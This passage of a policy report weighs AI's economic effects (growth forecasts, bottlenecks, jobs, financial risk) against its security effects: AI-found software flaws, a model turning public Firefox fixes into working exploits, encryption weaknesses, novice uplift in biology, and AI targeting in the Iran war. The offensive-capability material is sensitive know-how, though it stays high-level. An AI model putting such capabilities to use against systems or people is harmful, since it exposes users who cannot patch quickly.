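An economy growing at 2% a year, roughly normal for a rich country, doubles in 35 years. At 20% a year, it would double in under four years, fast enough to double three times while a child went through school.

Comparisons of these forecasts often mix up units. AI Frontiers describes a "25-fold" gap between a productivity gain of 0.71% and economic growth of 18%, but the first figure covers ten years and the second covers one, so the annual gap is more than 200-fold. Economists who start from similar equations can differ this much because they disagree about how much work AI can do cheaply and how much the remaining work limits growth.

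### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work:

1. Language models and related software could help with 19.9% of the economy's tasks, weighted by value.
2. Using AI would be profitable within ten years for only 23% of those tasks, which leaves 4.6% of the total.
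3. AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so total costs would fall by 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to about 0.53%, because early studies had measured AI on easy tasks and he expected smaller savings on hard ones. He defined hard tasks as those without a clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a persistent cough.

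AI progress has made several of these inputs out of date. The 19.9% comes from a 2023 assessment of what models like GPT-4 could speed up, made before agents could work through long projects. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, in which a firm often had to pay for a custom-built system. General-purpose models avoid much of that expense, and they are getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a September 2026 finding that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The 27% saving is an average from two experiments with early tools, one on writing and one on customer support.

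Updating the inputs raises the estimate a lot, but the gain is still limited. If AI were profitable on all 19.9% of tasks, productivity would rise by 2.9% over ten years. Doubling the cost saving as well would raise the gain to 5.7%. Even if AI also affected half of all tasks, the gain would be only about 14%, or 1.3% a year. Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better than his numbers, since METR found in November that models still lag on work that a computer cannot score.

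### Newer estimates by the same method

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to a wider range of occupations and finds that AI would make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) projects gains separately for 65 US industries and finds that AI would add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the methods, cites an Anthropic estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, based on data about how people use Claude. People choose to use Claude where it works well, so that estimate may be too high for tasks they don't use it for.

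The newest version, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), also covers wages and unemployment. This working paper from the Anthropic Institute models the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. Modest change makes the economy 1.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, slightly more than Acemoglu's method implies. Substantial change makes it 8.3% larger. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy is 32% larger and growth reaches 15% a year. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. Korinek, Jones and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it, and the median answers implied something close to the substantial scenario.

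In the extreme scenario, output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but workers as a group gain nothing because labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. If output without AI were 100, workers would receive 60. In this scenario, output is 132 and they receive about 59, while the income of people who own capital rises by about 80%. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34% higher, partly because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

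### Growth that feeds on itself

Much higher forecasts come from models in which AI can replace labour in general. In an ordinary economy, people are the limit. A country can build more machines every year, but it can't quickly add workers to run them, so each extra machine contributes less. If AI could do any job, building data centres would in effect add workers. In an economy that AI ran entirely, growth would be roughly

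g = sA − δ

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, A is the output that each dollar of capital produces in a year, and δ is the share of capital that wears out. If s is 25%, A is 0.4 and δ is 5%, the economy grows by 5% a year. If better chips and algorithms double A, growth rises to 15%, and a second doubling of A raises it to 35%. These values are only illustrative, but they show how growth could accelerate without any increase in the share of output that people reinvest.

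Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the most detailed model of this kind. In the model, investment buys chips and research, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho found that growth in the model could pass 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% required AI to automate about 50% to 70% of tasks. They then changed the model so that investors were uncertain, displaced workers could not move to other tasks, and developers captured only part of the value of their research. Growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation, about the same rate as the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

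GATE's default settings also give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. According to the model, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the planned cost of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why real investors spend so much less. The model's growth is probably high partly because it lets AI without a body replace people at every task, including work that needs robots. On the other hand, it leaves out how AI might speed up research in medicine, energy and other fields. Epoch AI advises against treating GATE's results as precise predictions.

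Most economists expect far less growth, even if AI becomes extremely capable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave a 14% chance that by 2030 AI would outperform software engineers, run companies as well as a competent chief executive and control robots that do nearly all household and factory work. Their median forecast for annual US growth in that scenario was 3.5%, compared with 2.5% overall. They also expected about 10 million fewer American jobs by 2050 because of AI. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, which excludes every growth rate that is likely according to GATE.

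| Estimate | Annual growth | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 2% | 35 |
| Acemoglu's gain added to the baseline | 2.07% | 34 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, highest gain added to the baseline | 2.9% | 24 |
| Economists' median if AI advances very rapidly | 3.5% | 20 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario in 2030 | 15% | 5 |
| GATE with 30% of tasks automated | 20% | 3.8 |

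### Bottlenecks

Economists doubt the high forecasts mainly because of bottlenecks, as *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) explains. Suppose a software firm spends half its budget on writing code and half on deciding what to build, checking it and selling it. If AI makes the code free but the firm still needs all the other work, it can spend its whole budget on that work and produce at most twice as much as before, however good the AI becomes at coding.

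Firms usually have some flexibility. They might run more automated tests, for example, so that people need to check less. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, firms need every kind of work in fixed proportions. At σ = 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of AI's work leads them to use about 5% more of it relative to human work. If tasks that make up a share s of costs become free, and σ is below 1, output per unit of cost rises by a factor of

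1 / (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 22 | 100 | 316 |

GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, and Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. If 30% of costs disappeared over five years, output would grow by about 20% a year with a σ of 0.6, but only 7% a year with a σ of zero. Nobody knows the right value for the whole economy, and the evidence comes from technologies that replaced far less human work than AI might.

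*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes an even lower value and bases the speed of automation on US history. Automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, yet growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second version, the entire economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth then explodes around 2060, but only once machines can do the last tasks still done by people. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the future resembles the past, and history is a poor guide to that because it contains no machine able to do most office work.

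The bottlenecks that limit growth don't limit harm in the same way. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that growth speeds up only after most of the weak links are fixed, whereas an attacker has to break only one. A model that is superhuman only at programming would add little to growth but could help someone hack the financial system.

### Freelance projects and software

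The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is the most direct test of how much paid work AI can do. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and evaluators judge whether a client would accept each result as at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about double that of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

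How much this rise matters economically depends on the cost of failure. A client who tries AI first still has to pay a freelancer if the result is bad. Trying AI saves money only if running the agent and checking its work cost less than the success rate times the freelancer's fee. For a $200 project, that limit was $5 in October 2025 and is now about $83. AI is probably worth trying for an animation, which a client can judge with a quick look, but an engineer may need hours to check a building plan. The index also leaves out projects that require teamwork or regular contact with the client. Its results show that AI can handle more than short, simple tasks, but not how much of the economy is ready to use it.

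Two studies of programmers show what happens when organisations do use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output meant the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) per engineer. It did not come close to doubling until the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and their output kept rising as they gained experience. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase.

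Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did. The share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise, so quality apparently held up, although some flaws take longer than a few months to appear. The case is evidence that AI can relieve a bottleneck as well as create one. But the company bought its staff unlimited access to AI tools, and developers chose when to start using them, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on what a typical firm would achieve.

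*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the study of 100,000 developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, measured the stages before release as well as software releases themselves, which rose by only 30%. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, because so many people now use AI privately that a current comparison group would be unreliable. Developers who used all the types of AI tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, saved 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects. The drop in gains from stage to stage implies a σ of about 0.25, lower than most growth models assume.

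Customers gained even less. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found that more new apps appeared in most of them, but total use during the apps' first three months did not increase. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have needed more time to find them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be more valuable. Still, a country that measured AI's effect by counting lines of code would greatly overestimate the benefit to its people.

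Evidence on the whole economy is more mixed. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the past decade. He believes firms are starting to benefit from their investments in AI. But one year is too short to establish a trend, and productivity can rise because of a business cycle or a change in the mix of jobs. In a survey of nearly 750 executives, Meyer, Sparks and colleagues (2026) found that AI had raised productivity, most of all in finance and highly skilled services, though the executives perceived larger gains than their firms' figures showed. Official statistics, however, may understate growth. Epoch AI estimates that they do so by about 0.3 percentage points in the US because they miss most of the income Nvidia generates there.

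### Young workers

If AI is replacing people, the effect should appear first among young workers, because they tend to do simpler tasks and firms can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The losses were mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them.

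Critics point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The decline also began when few firms used AI for serious work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answered these objections by comparing workers at the same firm in the same month, and by showing that the result holds without technology companies. This rules out trouble at particular firms as the cause, but many firms may still have hired too many junior programmers and then cut back.

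*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) found a similar pattern in the career records of 62 million American workers. Firms that advertised for people to introduce AI later employed fewer junior staff than other firms, mostly because they hired fewer. But these firms may have been planning to reorganise anyway. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations in Denmark to official records. It ruled out an average effect on pay or hours larger than about 1%. Its data ended in 2024, and an average over workers of all ages could hide losses among the youngest.

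Based on these studies, AI has probably reduced hiring for some entry-level jobs in the United States, but it probably had not caused widespread job losses by 2025. Most of the studies predate agents that can complete large projects. Korinek and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that effects on the overall labour market were still fairly muted. This is weak evidence that future effects will be small, because their modest and extreme scenarios hardly differ until after 2027.

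### Borrowing and the risk of a crash

Slower progress would bring a different economic danger, because investors have already put money into AI in expectation of a boom. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says AI investment has supported global growth but describes its financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. Both companies appear to be growing, but if the developer doesn't attract the customers it expects, both lose money at once.

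*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. That is more than double the previous year's figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial Stability* (2026). The Bank of England considered share prices "stretched" even after recent falls.

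The World Bank expected five American companies to invest about $775 billion in 2026. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, the companies would have to earn roughly $200 billion a year from that one year's spending, after running costs. Buildings last longer than chips, which lowers the figure somewhat. In a slowdown, new models would also take longer to make existing chips obsolete. But if open-weight models caught up, as in the UK government's Open Frontier scenario, competition would push prices down and the leading companies might never earn the money back.

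In July the Bank of England examined a hypothetical crash in AI shares and found that it could cut UK output by up to 2.2%, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). That is more than three times the productivity gain Acemoglu expected from ten years of AI in the United States, although an economy usually recovers some of what it loses in a crash. Governments would have less room to respond than in earlier crises because their debts and borrowing costs are higher. The Bank still judged British banks resilient, and on the same day it announced plans to reduce capital requirements for lenders that mainly serve the domestic market. Those lenders would then have less capital to absorb losses if that judgment proved wrong.

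### Tax and financial rules across borders

Governments can handle much of the disruption to jobs through domestic programmes, which require revenue but no treaty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 72% of economists supported retraining for people who lose work to AI. They expected retraining to add about 2.8 million Americans to the labour force if AI advanced very rapidly. Only 37% supported a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, partly because respondents thought it would lead people to stop working.

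Raising that revenue is harder. If income shifts from wages to profits, as in the extreme scenario, governments that rely on taxing wages will collect less just as more people need support. A worker in Manchester pays tax in Britain, but a company can hold its models and patents in a subsidiary in a low-tax country. A country that raises its corporate tax rate on its own may therefore lose the profits it hoped to tax. A tax on compute has a similar weakness, because developers can build their next data centre elsewhere.

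In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed, through the OECD, on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. The agreement shows that coordination is possible, but the agreement has since weakened. In January 2026, under US pressure, governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from its main cross-border rules. Countries can still collect the minimum tax on profits that those groups report on their territory, but this is little help to a country that buys AI from companies that report no profits there. A companion proposal, which never took effect, would have let countries tax a share of the largest companies' profits based on where their customers are. Reviving it would matter most to poorer countries, but it would require the consent of the United States, which has the most revenue to lose.

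Financial stability is more urgent and probably easier to cooperate on. A British pension fund may own the bonds of an American data centre that depends on a single developer's contract, and British regulators can't trace that whole chain by themselves. Central banks already share information and set common minimum standards for banks. They could extend this work by requiring lenders to disclose their exposure to AI, then jointly testing what would happen if AI companies missed their profit forecasts. No country would have to give up a technological lead to take part, and the exercise would be useful even if the boom continued.

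## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to look for weak links, so AI won't necessarily favour attackers, even though, as Jones points out, an attacker has to break only one. Who gains more depends on how hard it is to find a weakness compared with fixing it, how long a fix takes to reach everyone, and which side gets the new capability first.

Suppose defenders learn of a weakness H days before attackers do. They need F days to develop a fix and another U days to get it to users, while attackers need E days to turn the weakness into a working attack. The number of days for which users are exposed is then

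W = F + U − E − H

Suppose defenders need 30 days to write a fix and users need another 30 to install it, while attackers need 60 days to build an exploit. If both sides start at the same time, the fix arrives just in time. If AI cuts the time to write the fix to 10 days and the time to build the exploit to 2, users are exposed for 38 days, even though AI has helped both sides. Defenders would need a 38-day head start to prevent this. AI usually does least to shorten installation, which can take a week for a web browser but years for encryption equipment.

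### The surge in software flaws

Researchers and companies list publicly known software flaws in a shared catalogue, which gives each one a CVE number. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). By another count, there were 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In June, FIRST, the forum for security response teams, expected only about 66,000 for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. Some of it comes from VulnCheck and the code-sharing platform GitHub adding old flaws to the catalogue.

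Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* reports that attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws, a share that has stayed stable. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws would rise with the total, from about 670 in 2025 to 1,400 in 2026. VulnCheck had added 1,363 to its list of exploited flaws by mid-November.

Other figures are more reassuring. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could trace to AI-assisted searches, or 1.3%, so these were no more dangerous than the rest. Patrick Garrity, who did the analysis, concluded that frontier models were, for now, more likely to help defenders. However,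 his data mostly cover reported flaws, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it.

Attackers are also getting faster. Clubic reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. When VulnCheck published flaws in a controller that supermarkets use for refrigeration, its decoy systems recorded an attack within 1 hour and 40 minutes. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes for the device in March, so finding its flaws faster can't help its owners. French investigators found controllers of the same make among the equipment compromised when saboteurs attacked the refrigerators of about 700 supermarkets. France blames the attack on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

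### Finding flaws is cheaper than fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix critical software before attackers had a similar model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists. Defenders could eventually find nearly all of these flaws in a program if their number is limited and programmers don't add new ones just as quickly.

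Mozilla has a security team and can update its users' browsers automatically, but volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they have found it harder to keep up. On 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 4,866 flaws it had reported to maintainers and only 217 marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Just 15 of those fixes had come since early September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure".

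The ledger understates the project's results because it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). By the end of November, 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws were confirmed as patched, which left about seven in eight without a confirmed fix, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The recent rise in confirmed patches may partly reflect late record-keeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches.

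Checking the reports takes time too. Anthropic and six outside firms assessed 1,752 of the more serious findings and judged over 90% to be real, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). But the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws.

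Organisations with more resources are getting faster at fixing security flaws. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that customers of the security-testing company Synack took an average of 38 days to fix a flaw in 2025, down from 63 the year before. Firms that pay for such testing probably care more about security than most.

### When a fix helps the attacker

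Firefox's code is public, so attackers can read a security fix and learn where the flaw is before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could take advantage of this delay. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. The fastest took 12 hours. However, preparing the experiment cost more than $100,000, and a similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. Both browsers now ship updates every week, so an attack ready in 12 hours could leave users exposed for most of that week.

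Researchers who find a flaw normally give the developer time to fix it before they publish the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change takes effect in January 2027, and Google's Project Zero will cut its own period to 30 days a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic argues that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping it secret protects users for less time. A shorter deadline should push large companies to act sooner, but a volunteer developer with hundreds of unread reports might not fix the flaw before the details are published.

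So far, AI seems to help defenders who can check reports and install fixes quickly, and to hurt those who can't. Small firms, hospitals with old equipment and countries without a response team are more likely to be in the second group.

### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Digital signatures, a related method, prove who sent a message or a software update. Both depend on mathematical problems that should be too hard to solve. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

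The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that the findings don't break RSA-2048, the encryption standard that online finance relies on. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers.

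The US National Security Agency (NSA) nevertheless called the AI companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. On the same day it joined two other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, because replacing encryption takes years. The cryptographer Michele Mosca uses a simple inequality to show when to worry. If data must stay secret for S years, the switch takes M years and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in B years, some secrets will leak when

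S + M > B

A hospital that needs to keep records private for 20 years and takes five years to switch to new encryption is safe only if the old encryption holds for at least 25 years. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and no upgrade can protect data they have already copied.

No country can complete the switch to post-quantum encryption alone, because a secure connection works only if both ends support the new method. A bank that has switched may still have to accept older encryption from foreign partners. Timetables also differ. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved their switch to the first half of 2027. The US government moved its deadline from 2035 to 2030 earlier in the year, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. British guidance gives large organisations until 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition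 to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

The easier part of the post-quantum transition, upgrading encryption, is well under way. The internet company Cloudflare says 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already has post-quantum encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Digital signatures built into equipment are harder to change. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that owners may be unable to update them after purchase and may have to replace the hardware. Power companies and poorer governments, which often keep equipment for decades, would face some of the largest bills relative to their budgets.

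Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies reply that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That is probably true, but adversaries also have reason to steal the companies' discoveries. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Financial Times placed both companies at or just below level three on RAND's five-level security scale. Security at that level withstands ordinary hackers but not foreign intelligence services. A successful theft would end the defenders' head start years before the switch was complete.

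The new standards might eventually be broken too. In late November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on mathematics related to them. Cryptographers who reviewed it found no practical break and advised organisations to keep switching to the new standards, but to buy systems whose encryption can be replaced again.

### Biology: slower attacks and much slower defence

Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Those test results are weak evidence that the models would help novices, so researchers have run trials with people who have little laboratory experience.

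The best laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to work on a series of laboratory tasks with AI models or with the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series, compared with 7% of the internet group. Only four or five people in each group completed it, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The AI group did better on four of five individual tasks, but chance could also explain this. The pooled results suggest that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

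AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, and those with AI were about four times as accurate. Together, the trials suggest that in 2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge a novice lacked but little of the manual skill. Models have improved greatly since then, so the laboratory result may already be out of date. GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks too, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

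Defending against a pathogen is much slower than defending software, because a vaccine can't be sent out over the internet like a patch. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine eleven months later. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose. AI may shorten vaccine design, but design took only a small part of those eleven months. Trials, manufacturing and delivery took most of the time.

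A head start also helps defenders less against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. Software companies can fix a flaw before anyone attacks it, but scientists can't make a vaccine for a disease they haven't seen. They can prepare defences that work against many diseases, such as protective masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection. The main protection for now is that an attacker needs materials, equipment and skill as well as information. This makes biological attacks much rarer than cyberattacks and is a good reason to check orders for synthetic DNA in every country that sells it.

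### Targeting in the Iran war

Armed forces already use AI to attack. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

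AI's role in that strike is disputed. US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to press reports described by Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

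Human approval may not be much of a safeguard at that speed, because AI speeds up the choice of targets more than the checks that protect civilians. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Fifty teams working around the clock could each spend just over an hour per target, which might not be enough to discover that a building on an old map had become a school.

### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

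Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could find the nuclear weapons a country needs to retaliate. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argue that better sensors and data processing are already making these weapons easier to find. AI could make them easier still to find by searching satellite images and other signals faster than people can. A government that feared losing its arsenal might put its forces on higher alert or fire first in a crisis.

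A disarming strike would still be extremely difficult. If an attacker has a probability p of destroying each of n launchers, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one launcher survives is

1 − p^n

If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, and the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one launcher survives. With a 99% success rate, that chance is still 18%, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. The defender can also move its launchers, build decoys or add more weapons. But the attempts might not be independent, because a cyberattack on communications could disable many launchers at once.

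A government may act on its fears about a rival's abilities even if those fears are mistaken. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a RAND paper, Geist and Lohn warn that the mere belief in such a capability could be destabilising, though they also think better monitoring could reassure both sides. Faster warning systems are also dangerous, because responding sooner would leave less time to question an alarm. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov questioned a satellite warning of American missiles and correctly judged it to be false.

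### The window before open-weight models catch up

Limits on who can use a closed model protect people less once an open-weight model has the same abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks in early December. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

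These estimates are rough. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, found that open models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare and warns that releasing a model cannot be undone.

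That time can pass quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete cyberattacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the Firefox experiment supports their conclusion. Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This was useful, but Synack's customers needed more than twice as long for an average fix.

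The table compares a window of about six months with the time that different defences take.

| Defence | Time needed | Possible within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a browser update | About a week | Yes |
| Fixing a flaw in an organisation that tests its security | 38 days on average | Yes |
| Developing and testing a new vaccine | 11 months for Covid-19 | No |
| Replacing encryption across the US government | Until 2030 | No |

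Governments can therefore use the window mainly to fix software. They could arrange early access to closed models for hospitals, power companies and foreign response teams, and pay people to check reports and write fixes for open-source projects. Most organisations can't fix everything, so they also need to know what to fix first. According to Clubic, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, dropped its fixed deadlines in June and told organisations to start with flaws attackers are using and machines anyone can reach from the internet. Developers can help by keeping fixes private until they are ready to deliver them.

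Defences that take years to build have to be started before anyone knows they are needed. Six months' warning from a frontier model is too short for encryption and pandemics, so governments would have to start replacing equipment and preparing broad medical defences now. They could also ask developers to test open-weight models for dangerous abilities before release, because developers can't prevent misuse afterwards. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued a call to action on AI-enabled cyber threats in June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads it as an admission that governments can no longer restrict these abilities to well-meaning users.

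### If progress slowed now

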